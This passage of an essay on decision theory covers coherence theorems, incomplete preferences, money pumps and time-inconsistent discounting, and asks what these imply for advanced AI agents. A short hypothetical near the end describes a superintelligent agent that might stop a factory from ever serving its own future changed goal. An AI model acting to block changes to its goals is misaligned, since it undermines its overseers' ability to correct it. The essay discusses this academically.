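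*Coherence theorem* has a strict and a loose sense. The critics use the term strictly, only for results linked to dominated strategies. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses it loosely when it calls von Neumann and Morgenstern's result "the classical coherence theorem".

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that there are no coherence theorems in the strict sense. He was responding to an argument that writers on AI safety had used for about fifteen years.

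1. Unless an agent is representable as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Therefore such agents will be representable as maximizing expected utility.

Thornley checked the theorems that writers had cited for the first premise and found that none of them supports it.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
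|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann-Morgenstern; Savage | Agents that satisfy certain axioms maximize expected utility | Any link to dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss | Any constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any constraint on preferences, and any link to losses |
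| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximizes expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that violating an axiom leaves an agent worse off. Anyone who thinks it does has to show, for each axiom, that violations lead to dominated strategies. Gustafsson attempts this with money-pump arguments, which depend on assumptions about how agents make a sequence of choices. Thornley does not count the conclusions of these arguments as theorems. This disagreement is mostly verbal, since any valid argument can be turned into a theorem by including its assumptions in the statement. The important question is whether the assumptions are true of the agents being discussed.

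Gustafsson's arguments also build on one another. The argument for transitivity assumes completeness, and the argument for independence assumes both. The argument for continuity, which he says is only almost a money pump, assumes the other three axioms. All three arguments therefore fail if the argument for completeness fails.

### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that lacks a preference between two options may be indifferent, or it may have a preferential gap, meaning that it can't rank them, even as equal. If one option improves slightly, an indifferent agent will prefer it, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference. On day 9 the 60-or-100 agent values both rewards at 40. If the smaller reward rose to 61, its value would be 40.7 and the agent would prefer it, so the agent is indifferent and its preferences are complete. Sartre's young man may have a preferential gap.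 If the Free French offered him an extra week's pay, he would probably be no closer to deciding whether to leave his mother.

Someone choosing between options will have to do something, but his choice won't show that he ranked them. Completeness is a substantial requirement because it rules out preferential gaps. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory and found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

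No single utility function can represent an agent with gaps of this kind. John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, give the example of someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant having equal utilities, mushroom and pepperoni would both have the same utility as anchovy, and therefore as each other, which contradicts the preference for pepperoni. A set of utility functions can represent this person if we say she prefers one option to another only when every function in the set ranks it higher.

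### Thornley's policy

The simplest money pump against preferential gaps has two steps. Suppose a woman can't rank an apple against an orange, even if the apple is slightly bruised. She swaps a sound apple for an orange, then swaps the orange for a slightly bruised apple. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up with a bruised apple when she could have kept a sound one.

Her preferences allow this result but don't require it, since she could also have kept the orange. Thornley proposes a policy under which she never chooses anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the sound apple, so the policy guarantees that she refuses the bruised one and keeps the orange.

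Thornley argues that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it can predict its own later choices. In a conflict, the agent would have turned down some option X and would now have to choose between Y, which it likes less than X, and Z, which it likes less than Y. The policy forbids Y, so the agent would have to take Z although it prefers Y. But by transitivity it also likes Z less than X, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept X.

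Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, develops the idea into a formal rule. At each step the agent considers the plans it still finds acceptable, and picks any that was not worse than another of them at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent with this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when uncertain about the world. The proof requires only Suzumura consistency, not transitivity. Suzumura consistency means that if a chain of "at least as good as" rankings leads from X to Y, the agent does not strictly prefer Y to X. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more of preferences than this.

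### Gustafsson's case for completeness

Gustafsson anticipated policies like Thornley's a year earlier. In *Money-Pump Arguments* he accepts that a pump that merely permits a loss does not convincingly exploit someone, and he constructs one that he thinks forces the loss. In a version with the apple and the orange, the woman has the apple and knows that a trader will make her up to four offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one.

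1. She pays one penny and keeps the apple.
2. She pays two pence and keeps the apple.
3. She swaps the apple for the orange.
4. She swaps the apple for the orange and also pays a penny.

If she refuses all four offers, she keeps the apple without paying anything. Suppose that she has no preference between the apple and the orange, and that taking a penny or two off either one doesn't give her a preference. At the fourth offer she might then accept or refuse. So if she refuses the third, she may end up with the orange less a penny, which is worse than the orange, and she can't end up with anything she prefers to the orange. Gustafsson concludes that she should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer she is therefore choosing between the apple less two pence and the orange, and might choose either. For the same reason as before, she should accept the first offer and pay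 a penny for an apple she already had, since refusing could leave her with the apple less two pence and can't get her anything she prefers to the apple less a penny.

With Thornley's policy, she keeps her penny. After refusing to pay a penny for the apple, she won't pay two pence for it, and after refusing the orange for nothing, she won't pay for it. She can refuse every offer without taking any precaution.

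Gustafsson answers that the policy gives weight to a sunk cost. When the woman chooses between the orange and the bruised apple, the sound apple is already gone, and he thinks only her preferences between the remaining options should guide her. The underlying principle, which he calls decision-tree separability, is that whether a choice is rational can't depend on parts of the decision tree that the agent can no longer reach.

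This is a plausible principle about reasons, but it's less useful for predicting what advanced machines will do. A machine could follow Thornley's policy because its designers or its training gave it that disposition, whether or not its past refusals give it a reason to. The policy also never requires the agent to give up anything it prefers. Thornley therefore seems to have the stronger argument about AI. Gustafsson's claim that rationality requires completeness depends on whether rationality also requires separability.

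### Replies to Thornley

Some critics replied that anyone can assemble a coherence theorem from existing results. A trader could charge an agent with cyclic preferences a penny for each swap around the cycle, and could exploit preferential gaps by swapping options in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle. If these money pumps establish transitivity and completeness, the complete class theorem supplies the rest of the coherence theorem.

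Thornley answered that his policy blocks the second of these pumps, and that the first establishes only acyclicity, meaning that strict preferences don't form a cycle. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, makes the same point about the classic money pump. Gustafsson illustrates the difference between acyclicity and transitivity with a coffee drinker who can't taste one extra lump of sugar but can taste two. She is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three, but prefers three to one. Her preferences violate transitivity even though her strict preferences contain no cycle.

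The critics could extend their argument to some of these cases. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C. Starting with C, it pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A. It then trades A for C plus a dollar, since the dollar breaks the tie. It now has C again and is a dollar poorer. Thornley granted that this counts against indifference between A and C. But if the agent has a preferential gap between them, the extra dollar need not break the tie, so the agent can refuse the last trade. The case for transitivity therefore depends on completeness again.

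Wentworth and Lorell raised the problem of missed gains. Suppose their pizza eater has a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. If she trades only for things she strictly prefers, she keeps the mushroom and misses the pepperoni. Thornley replied that an agent that looks ahead will make both swaps. Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers are coming. Thornley answered that an uncertain agent can treat the anchovy as a lottery with some chance of leading to pepperoni. If the agent misses a gain it could not have foreseen, the cause is a lack of information rather than a flaw in its preferences.

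Others defended completeness more directly, arguing that an agent with a gap differs only slightly from one that maximizes expected utility, and that it is usually easy to describe an equally capable agent without the gap. Thornley accepted that an agent with one gap is a minor exception, but an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. He also allowed that the most powerful agents people build may turn out to be close to expected-utility maximizers, but he denied that the theorems and money pumps show that they must become so.

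One might also worry that the policy gradually completes the agent's preferences, since an agent that will always choose the orange over the bruised apple from now on looks like one that prefers the orange. Petersen answers with a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once it starts walking toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but when it set out it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves that, for agents that can't foresee all their options, no completion occurs unless new options appear. The number of mutually incomparable options limits any completion that does occur.

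### Later views of completeness

Later work has mostly argued against requiring completeness. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) reviews the arguments of Gustafsson, Thornley and Petersen and concludes that rationality does not require coherence in the sense of expected utility theory. It adds that many decision theorists require only that there be a coherent way to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. *Choices without preferences* (2025), in *Psychological Review*, calls the completeness axiom "neither normatively compelling nor psychologically plausible" and uses incomplete preferences to explain several well-known anomalies in human choice.

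*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects to the way developers collect preference data to align AI systems. People generally have to say which of two answers they prefer, and can't report that the answers are incomparable. A fully rational person may then look less than rational, because she has to give rankings she doesn't have. *Math for AI safety*, by contrast, offers the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as one reason to expect agents to maximize expected utility. Its main reservation is that no real agent has the computing power to compare every possible course of events.

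### Past refusals and changing preferences

The axiom of completeness concerns a single moment, but the dispute about it has come to concern conduct over time. Thornley's policy makes the woman's choice between the orange and the bruised apple depend on what she refused earlier, so someone who knew only her preferences and present options could not predict her choice. Adrian Piper argues in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic* that money pumps and cyclical choice always involve a sequence of times, contrary to Gustafsson's earlier attempt to state the money-pump argument for a single time.

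Even so, these arguments don't cover preference reversals, because Gustafsson holds the agent's preferences fixed from the first offer to the last. He relies on this in answering the philosopher Brian Hedden, who compares an agent in a money pump to two players in a prisoner's dilemma, whose joint loss doesn't make either irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players have different preferences, whereas the stages of one agent in a money pump share the same preferences and should be able to coordinate. That reply doesn't work against the 60-or-100 agent, whose preferences on day 0 and day 10 conflict much as the players' do.

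Thornley and Petersen also assume stable preferences. Suppose that on day 0 the 60-or-100 agent turns down the 60 for the 100, and that on day 10 someone offers it an immediate 55 in exchange for the 100. Thornley's policy forbids taking the 55 because it is worse than the 60 the agent turned down. But the agent now values the 100 at only 50, so it prefers the 55. His proof that the policy never conflicts with an agent's preferences fails here because it combines rankings from both days as if the agent held them simultaneously. To follow the policy, the agent would have to act against its present preference, as the woman with the wine does whenever she keeps her morning resolution.

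## Whether an agent that reverses can be exploited

On day 10 the 60-or-100 agent wants to give up the 100 that it wanted on day 0. A trader who knew this in advance might be able to charge the agent for satisfying each preference in turn. Whether he succeeds depends on what the agent expects itself to do later and whether it keeps to its plans.

### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

Since Strotz, economists have classified people who face such reversals by how they plan. A naive planner chooses the plan that looks best now and mistakenly assumes that it will carry the plan out. In *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024), the naive agent works out a new best plan at every step, takes that plan's first action, and disregards the rest. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) defines a naive agent as one that expects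 its future self to assign options the same discounted values as its present self.

A sophisticated planner correctly predicts its later choices and picks the best action now, taking those choices as fixed. If it can, it may also commit itself by removing a later option, as Odysseus did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast.

Edward McClennen's resolute planner leaves the option open but keeps to its original plan, even if it would now prefer to do something else.

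In the 1970s, the economist Peter Hammond used the example of a potential addict to compare naive and sophisticated planning. The potential addict would most like to try a drug and then stop, would next prefer never to try it, and would least like to become addicted. Once he has tried the drug, he will prefer to go on. A naive planner tries it, expecting to stop, and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated planner never starts. A resolute person would try it and stop, but many people would doubt that anyone should rely on resolve with a drug like heroin.

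These differences matter only when preferences reverse, so an exponential agent has nothing to guard against and nothing to resist.

### A pump for the 60-or-100 agent

Suppose the agent is entitled to the 60 on day 10. On day 0 a trader offers to replace it with the 100 on day 12 for a fee of 1 unit, paid immediately. The agent values the 100 at 14.3 and the 60 at 10, so if it is naive it accepts. On day 10 the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another unit. The agent now values the 60 at 60 and the 100 at 50, so it accepts again. It ends up with the 60 it started with but has paid two fees, which is worse by its preferences on either day than keeping the 60 and never trading.

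The trader could charge more, almost 4.3 units for the first exchange and almost 10 for the second, or about 14.3 in all. But he can't repeat the trades with the same pair of rewards, because the agent takes the 60 and leaves. An agent with cyclic preferences would keep paying as long as the trader kept offering swaps. The 60-or-100 agent reverses once per pair, so the trader needs a new pair each time.

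A sophisticated agent refuses the first exchange because it foresees that it would later pay to undo it. But if undoing the exchange cost more than 10 units, the agent would pay the first fee, because it could then count on keeping the 100.

Now suppose the agent starts with the 100 and can exchange it for the 60 on day 10 at no charge. On day 0, a trader offers to remove this option for a fee of 1 unit. The sophisticated agent pays because it prefers the 100 on day 0 and knows it would otherwise switch on day 10. It could have kept the 100 without paying the fee by not switching. The naive agent sees no need to pay, so it keeps the option and uses it.

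| Planner | Starts with the 60 and can pay to swap each way | Starts with the 100 and a free option to switch |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The 60, less two fees | The 60 |
| Sophisticated | The 60 | The 100, less one fee |
| Resolute | The 100, less one fee | The 100 |

The resolute agent pays a fee if it starts with the 60, but it gets the 100 in return and keeps it. It doesn't pay in either case for something it could have had for nothing. The naive agent does so once, with the first trader. The sophisticated agent's foresight protects it from that trader but leads it to make the same mistake once with the second.

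An agent can also lose in these ways without meeting a trader. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* describes a walker who plans naively and so takes a route that is poor whether she would rather eat at a vegetarian café or a doughnut shop.

Delaying a task can have the same effect. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models an agent that weighs effort now b times as heavily as the same effort later. Suppose b is 2, and a task due on Wednesday takes 6 units of effort on Monday, 10 on Tuesday or 17 on Wednesday. On Monday, the naive agent counts doing the task now as 12, so it plans to do it on Tuesday for 10. On Tuesday, it counts doing the task now as 20, so it waits again and spends 17 units on Wednesday. The sophisticated agent foresees the second delay, so on Monday it compares 12 with 17 and does the task immediately, with 6 units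 of effort.

Knowing about the bias doesn't remove it, though. If the task were due on Tuesday, the sophisticated agent would compare 12 with 10 on Monday and wait, so its total effort would be 10 instead of 6.

### From a loss to a charge of irrationality

People lose money in many ways without being irrational, so a critic needs further principles to show that these losses reveal a fault in the agent's preferences. The usual argument is as follows.

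1. A rational agent does not carry out one series of choices if it could have carried out another that it prefers at every stage.
2. A rational agent judges each choice only by what it can still bring about, using the preferences it has at the time.
3. An agent with the 60-or-100 agent's preferences that follows the second rule will break the first in some situations, even if it foresees everything.
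4. Therefore no rational agent has such preferences.

The first premise is about how to evaluate a series of choices as a whole. The second is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability. Hammond made a version of it central to his defence of expected utility in the 1980s. The conclusion in effect requires time consistency, which economists also call dynamic consistency.

The sophisticated agent that pays to remove its option illustrates the third premise. The agent might object that on day 0 it could not have kept the 100 for free, because it had no way to make itself refuse the 60 on day 10. Gustafsson considers a similar objection on behalf of agents with cyclic preferences. He agrees that the agent's first choice may be sensible, but answers that the argument is against the preferences, because they put the better plan out of reach.

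This answer is less effective against a reversal. A cycle is a fault in preferences held at the same time, whereas the 60-or-100 agent's ranking is acceptable on each day. The argument was supposed to prove that the two rankings ought to agree, so it can't assume that they should.

### Whether the past can matter

Defenders of resolute choice reject the second premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier held that a rational agent deliberates in whichever way best serves its concerns, even if that way doesn't pick the best action at each moment. A resolute 60-or-100 agent that starts with the 100 gets it without paying, so it deliberates better than the sophisticated agent, at least as judged from day 0.

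The obvious objection is that on day 10 the resolute agent passes up something it values at 60 for something it values at 50, only because of a plan it made earlier. But in 1989 the economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin, and she would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either. She tosses it, and Abigail wins. If only what lies ahead matters, the mother is in the same position as before and ought to toss again, and keep tossing after every result. But of course she gives Abigail the treat, because Benjamin has had his chance.

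A defender of separability can accept the mother's behaviour by describing the outcomes more fully. Giving Abigail the treat after a fair toss is a different outcome from giving it to her without a toss, so the mother can look only at what lies ahead and still stop tossing. Gustafsson allows us to distinguish outcomes when it is rational to care about the difference. But he doesn't allow us to distinguish paying for an apple from paying for an apple we could have kept for free. If every such difference counted, he argues, no series of choices could be irrational.

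Machina was defending people who violate the independence axiom, and his example helps the 60-or-100 agent less than it helps the mother. Her attitude to fairness is the same before and after the toss. If the agent similarly cares, on day 10, about having planned to wait, it may like getting 60 and breaking its plan less than getting 100, in which case its preference hasn't reversed. If it doesn't care about the plan, the example gives it no reason to follow the plan. McClennen has to say that following the plan is rational even then, which is much harder to believe.

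Sometimes an agent can avoid trouble without being resolute. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman give the example of someone who takes a break from an important memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing never determines whether she finishes the memo, but enough extra seconds will prevent her from finishing. She can stop in time without resolving beforehand when to stop, as long as she occasionally does something other than what she would most like to do at that moment. This is a sensible way to think about saving for retirement, where no single contribution matters much, but it doesn't help on day 10, when a single choice determines the outcome.

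### Hedden and the rationality of moments

*Consistency in Choice and Credence* (Hedden 2012) argues against the first premise. One of its cases, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a 20-year-old Russian nobleman who is a fervent leftist and knows that by middle age he will be just as fervent a rightist. At 60 he will inherit $100,000. He can sign a contract now that will give $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel each other out, so at both ages he would rather make neither than both.

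At 20 the nobleman prefers to sign the gift to the left, no matter what he expects to do at 60. If his older self gives nothing, the left gains, and if his older self gives to the right, the early gift offsets that gift. At 60 he prefers to give to the right, no matter what he did at 20. He therefore makes both gifts and wastes the whole inheritance, even though he can foresee this. The naive 60-or-100 agent could have avoided its two fees with a little foresight, but foresight doesn't help the nobleman unless he can also bind his older self.

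Hedden denies that this makes the agent's preferences irrational. He argues that what a person rationally ought to do depends on her options, and that her options at any time are only the decisions she can make at that time. One reason he gives involves a hiker who comes to a flooded river. She is able to wade across, but she seriously doubts that she is. It would be odd to call her irrational for looking for another crossing, so wading across can't be an option for her merely because she is able to do it. But she can decide then and there to try. A series of actions spread over 40 years is even less under a person's control at any one time, so Hedden concludes that it can't be rational or irrational.

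On this view, we have to judge the naive agent's two decisions separately. On day 0 it decided to get the 100 and keep it, which was right given its belief that it would do so. On day 10 it reopened the question and decided to take the 60, which was right given its preferences by then. Its error was a false belief about itself. If the agent has been through the same thing twenty times, that belief may well be irrational, but the fault is still in its beliefs, not its preferences.

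Hedden's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma also applies to the nobleman. His younger and older selves are the two prisoners, and neither is irrational.

A critic can reply that two prisoners have no duty to act as one agent, whereas a person has to live as one. In a footnote, Hedden mentions a position of this kind, on which rationality requires the ability to make decisions that bind one later. Someone who holds it could say that the nobleman lacks this ability. But as Hedden points out, that would criticize the nobleman's lack of self-control, not his preferences.

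Another objection is that Hedden's view excuses too much, since an agent with cyclic preferences could also say that each of its trades was reasonable. Hedden answers that such preferences are irrational for a reason that doesn't depend on the agent losing money. If an agent should prefer one thing to another only when there is more reason to want it, and "more reason" is transitive, then the reasons can't support all the preferences in a cycle.

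Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, quotes a related remark about betting by the philosopher David Lewis. Lewis thought the problem with a person who would accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss is that they have two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. He thought the danger of losing money was beside the point, because "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". Lewis meant this to cover bets made at different times too. But the 60-or-100 agent's two opinions about exchanging the 60 for the 100 are ten days apart, and people are generally allowed to change their minds. To call this change a fault, one would have to show that nearness is a bad reason for preferring something.

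Hedden's argument therefore seems to show that we can't conclude an agent's preferences are irrational just because they lead to a loss. It doesn't show that the preferences are rational, and he doesn't claim that it does.

### Greene on success

Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, judges rationality by results instead. He argues that rational ways of deciding and preferring are those that reliably produce whatever the agent values, given what it believes. He quotes McClennen, who described his own book as "a brief for rationality as a positive capacity, not a liability". Judged by results, Greene argues, a bias toward the present is a defect, because people who have it lead worse lives than they otherwise would.

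Greene has to explain why a person should make a sacrifice for her own future but may refuse to make it for a stranger. He uses an idea that the philosopher David Brink calls compensation. Someone who gives up a smaller good now for a larger one later receives the larger good herself, but she usually gets nothing in return when she gives something up for a stranger. So Greene can argue against favouring the near future without having to conclude that it's wrong to favour oneself over others.

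This criticism applies to impatience, not reversal, and an agent can be impatient without ever reversing. An exponential agent with δ = 0.7 that gets ten successive offers of 60 or 100 takes the 60 every time, for a total of 600. It never changes its mind, so no trader can charge it for doing so. A sophisticated hyperbolic agent that pays 1 unit each time to remove the option of taking the 60 ends up with 990. If success means the total collected, the agent that reverses does far better than the consistent one. Greene accepts this kind of result. He rejects what he calls the economic view, on which any consistent discounting is permissible. He complains that, on that view, children who can't wait a few minutes for a second marshmallow merely discount more steeply than the rest of us.

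The best reply to Greene is that his measure of success assumes what he needs to show. On day 10 the agent prefers 60 now to 100 in two days, and it gets the 60. To call this a failure, we have to add up goods across its life without regard to when they come, which the agent refuses to do. Greene can answer that an agent who waits on day 10 is compensated, because the same agent enjoys the 100 on day 12. Someone who shares Hedden's focus on moments will say that the agent on day 10 makes the sacrifice and the agent on day 12 gets the benefit. The dispute then depends on whether we should assess whole lives or single moments, and we can't settle that by appealing to the pump or the total of 990.

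Greene's standard is more useful for ordinary purposes. The woman with the wine judges, at most times, that she would do better if she could stay sober. This gives her a reason to keep wine out of the house, though it doesn't show that she is irrational at seven o'clock.

### Callender on the exponential standard

Callender asks why exponential discounting should be the standard of rationality. He builds what he considers the best argument for it, then rejects it. The argument uses Halevy's three properties. If an agent's preferences are not time consistent, others can exploit the agent. If they are not time invariant, the agent cares about the calendar date for its own sake, which seems arbitrary. Halevy showed that an agent whose preferences are both time consistent and time invariant must also be stationary, and with some standard assumptions a stationary agent discounts exponentially.

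Callender doubts both parts. Only someone who knows that a hyperbolic agent will change its mind, and at what prices, can exploit it. People rarely meet anyone like that, so it may be reasonable to assume they won't. He adds that preferences can reverse in theory without ever doing so in a person's lifetime. One discounter might weight three successive periods at 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and another at 1, 0.5 and 0.24. Only the first is exponential, but if each period lasts for decades, or nobody offers them a bet on which they would choose differently, their lives will look the same.

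He also thinks that time consistency is too strict a requirement. People would have to want later what they earlier expected to want, even though tastes, values and circumstances change in the meantime. If a man explained that he bought a bright orange car because he had preferred one ten years ago, we would find him strange. And exponential discounting guarantees only that a person keeps to his plan, so someone impatient enough can still spend a fortune in one weekend and regret it on Monday.

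Several of these points concern changes other than the reversals at issue here, which happen merely because a reward comes close. The man with the orange car has had ten years to acquire new tastes, and people who discount steeply because their lives are dangerous are responding to real risks. The children in the marshmallow experiments were not told when the experimenter would return, and Callender cites work arguing that it can be rational to stop waiting in such a situation.

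Callender describes the best reply, which is to limit the standard to cases where little else changes. Someone who sets an alarm at night will be much the same person eight hours later and will still want an income. Callender accepts that it makes sense in such cases to avoid preferences that defeat one's own plans. He suspects that these cases are rare, but they include the standard examples of reversal, since the woman with the wine and Ann both change their minds within a day. So Callender has a strong case against using exponential discounting to judge how people plan over decades, but a weaker one against criticising the drinker.

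### Whether anyone collects

A trader who tried to pump the 60-or-100 agent would be taking a risk. After the first exchange, he is due to receive 60 on day 10 and owes the agent 100 on day 12. If the agent swaps back, the trader keeps two fees of 1 unit each. If it doesn't, he loses 40, minus the one fee he has collected. If he doesn't discount future payments, he needs to be more than 95% sure that the agent will reverse to expect a profit. Even if he charges the highest fees the agent would pay, he needs to be about 71% sure.

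Few people are that predictable. Only 32% of the students in Halevy's main experiment became more impatient as the money came close. A trader who made this offer to people at random, and found the same share of reversals among those who accepted it, would lose heavily. He would first have to find out who reverses and by how much. Levy also mentions Frederic Schick's suggestion that someone in a money pump can notice what is happening and stop trading. A naive agent that has paid twice might learn to anticipate its own reversals and so become sophisticated.

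Competition also protects the agent. In a working paper from the 2000s, David Laibson and Leeat Yariv studied markets in which consumers may have inconsistent preferences and mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour. A monopolist could exploit such consumers, but Laibson and Yariv argued that in a competitive market no consumer makes a series of trades that simply leaves her with less than she started with. The 60-or-100 example suggests why. If one trader earns 14 units from the agent's two exchanges, another can offer the same exchanges for 13, and traders keep undercutting each other until their fees only cover their costs.

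Competition between traders lowers the price of switching, but it doesn't stop the agent from switching. The agent still ends up with the 60 on day 10, and cheaper exchanges make it easier to give up the 100. Similarly, a drinker who had planned not to drink one evening can buy wine at a fair price from any of several shops. The failure of the plan is often a larger loss than the money paid to traders, and it can happen without any trader making a profit.

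If people foresee such costs, some of them should want to restrict their own later choices. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin tested this with a bank in the Philippines. The bank offered 710 clients a savings account that they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. It paid no extra interest, so a consistent saver had little reason to want it, yet 202 clients (28%) opened one. In 2010, Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman reported on a stricter contract for smokers, also in the Philippines. Smokers deposited their own money and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. About 11% of those offered the contract signed up.

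These figures show that some people will give up flexibility to hold themselves to a plan, as sophisticated planners would. We can infer much less from them about the majority who declined. Some may be naive and see no need for a restriction. Consistent or resolute people don't need one, and people who control themselves by treating each choice as a sign of their later ones may not either. Others may expect to reverse but still want access to their savings in case they fall ill or lose a job. The 60-or-100 agent avoids this drawback of a locked account only because nothing unexpected ever happens to it.

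## Whether one utility function can describe an agent that reverses

No function that assigns one number to each reward can match the 60-or-100 agent's rankings on both day 0 and day 10. Anyone who wants a single function has to assign the numbers to something other than the rewards, or treat one of the rankings as a mistake.

### Utility over whole histories

One option is to assign numbers to everything the agent does. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI safety, gives a recipe that works for any agent. Let h be a history, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far, and let a be an action it could take next. Then

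U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take a after h, and 0 if it would not

The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved differently would score less, so the agent maximizes U. For the 60-or-100 agent, naming the 100 on day 0 scores 1, and so does taking the 60 on day 10. The two scores don't conflict, because they are for different actions after different histories.

The recipe needs a small change for agents that can stop the scoring. Suppose an agent's policy is to switch itself off on day 5. If it stayed on, it would lose that day's point but could earn more later, so switching off would no longer maximize U. We can fix this by giving 0 to every step after the first departure from the policy.

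The recipe fits any behaviour because it copies the behaviour into the function. To write U down, an observer must know what the agent would do after every history. If he has watched the agent only up to day 9, one version of U gives 1 to taking the 60 the next day, and another gives 1 to waiting. Both fit everything he has seen, so he can't use U to predict which the agent will do. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise notes that, whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

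The function can't be used to identify bad planning either. The naive agent in the last section paid a trader two fees and ended up with the 60 it started with. Under Shah's recipe, that was the best thing it could have done, and so is every trade made by an agent that pays to trade in a cycle.

Shah considers whether this makes the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem empty. He answers that most of the axioms are about lotteries, and an observer who knows only what an agent does in a world without chance never sees it compare them. Without lotteries, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which the observer can guarantee by ranking the chosen history first. If the observer could also ask the agent to choose among lotteries over histories, its answers might well violate independence. The theorem therefore restricts an agent's preferences much more than it restricts a record of its actions.

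Shah's recipe shows only that one utility function can describe what the agent does. Restricting the function, for example by requiring it to be simple, could give that claim some predictive content, but the recipe includes no such restriction.

### Goals with dates

Putting dates into the agent's goal might give a more informative function. In an online discussion, *Terminal goal vs Intelligence*, posters argue about when a superintelligent agent will start a paperclip factory, the only action open to it. The agent's terminal goal, the thing it wants for its own sake, is to make cups, but it knows that this goal will change to making paperclips on New Year's Eve.

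The person who posed the question thinks an intelligent agent would start making paperclips at once, since it knows it will soon want them. One commenter calls goals that change like this irrational and doubts that the agent meets von Neumann and Morgenstern's requirements. Another holds that the agent has a single unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips", and compares it to an order for "grue" cups, where "grue" means green until 2025 and blue after that. A factory filling that order would switch from green to blue paint at New Year while still pursuing the same goal.

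The charge of irrationality goes further than the theorem does, because the agent may satisfy the axioms both in December and in January. But the description in terms of a single goal also claims more than it seems to. Suppose the agent's utility is

(cups made before New Year) + w × (paperclips made afterwards)

where w is the value of a paperclip, measured in cups. If w is 0.01, then in December the agent will give up one cup for 1,000 extra paperclips in January, since they are worth ten cups to it. An agent that cares only about cups until its goal changes would refuse the same offer, and would refuse a million paperclips too. To match its choices in December, w has to be 0. But in January the agent works for nothing except paperclips, so w has to be positive. No single value fits both months.

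The single goal therefore fits only an agent that already cares, before New Year, about the paperclips it will make afterwards. Both agents make cups in December and paperclips in January, so an observer could tell them apart only by offering them a trade between the months. The poster who called changing goals irrational accepts that an agent that consistently prefers cups before New Year and paperclips after it could work out an exchange rate and "just do the math".

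The original question has no definite answer because it doesn't specify what the agent wants in December. If the agent wants as many cups as possible whenever they are made, it has a reason to stop the factory from ever making paperclips. If it cares only about cups made before New Year, it is indifferent to the factory, as some posters point out, and might start it at any time or not at all. It has a reason to start the factory early only if it already cares about getting what it will want later, and being intelligent doesn't make it care about that.

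When a dated goal fits an agent's behavior, it supports the claim that one lasting set of aims drives the agent. But a dated goal doesn't explain the 60-or-100 agent, because that agent reverses its ranking of rewards that already have dates.

### Finer outcomes

We could divide the outcomes further. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a man called Joe who chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is at the front of the counter. His choices look inconsistent if we treat cake at the front and cake at the back as the same thing. But Joe may see them as different options, in which case his ranking is consistent. The paper takes this idea from the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that decision theory has no "unproblematically given 'same things'".

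For the 60-or-100 agent, we might distinguish three outcomes and give them these utilities:

- 10 for getting the 100 when the 60 was not available
- 6 for taking the 60
- 5 for waiting for the 100 when the 60 was available

An agent with this function commits itself to the 100 on day 0 if it can, and takes the 60 on day 10 if it can't. The function is more useful than Shah's because it rules out some behaviour, such as turning down a free commitment.

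It doesn't describe the original agent, though. An agent with these utilities thinks on both day 0 and day 10 that taking an available 60 is better than holding out for the 100. The hyperbolic agent prefers the 100 on day 0, so it hopes to hold out. The two agents might behave identically, but if asked on day 0 what they wanted to do when the 60 became available, they would give different answers.

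### Utility over menus

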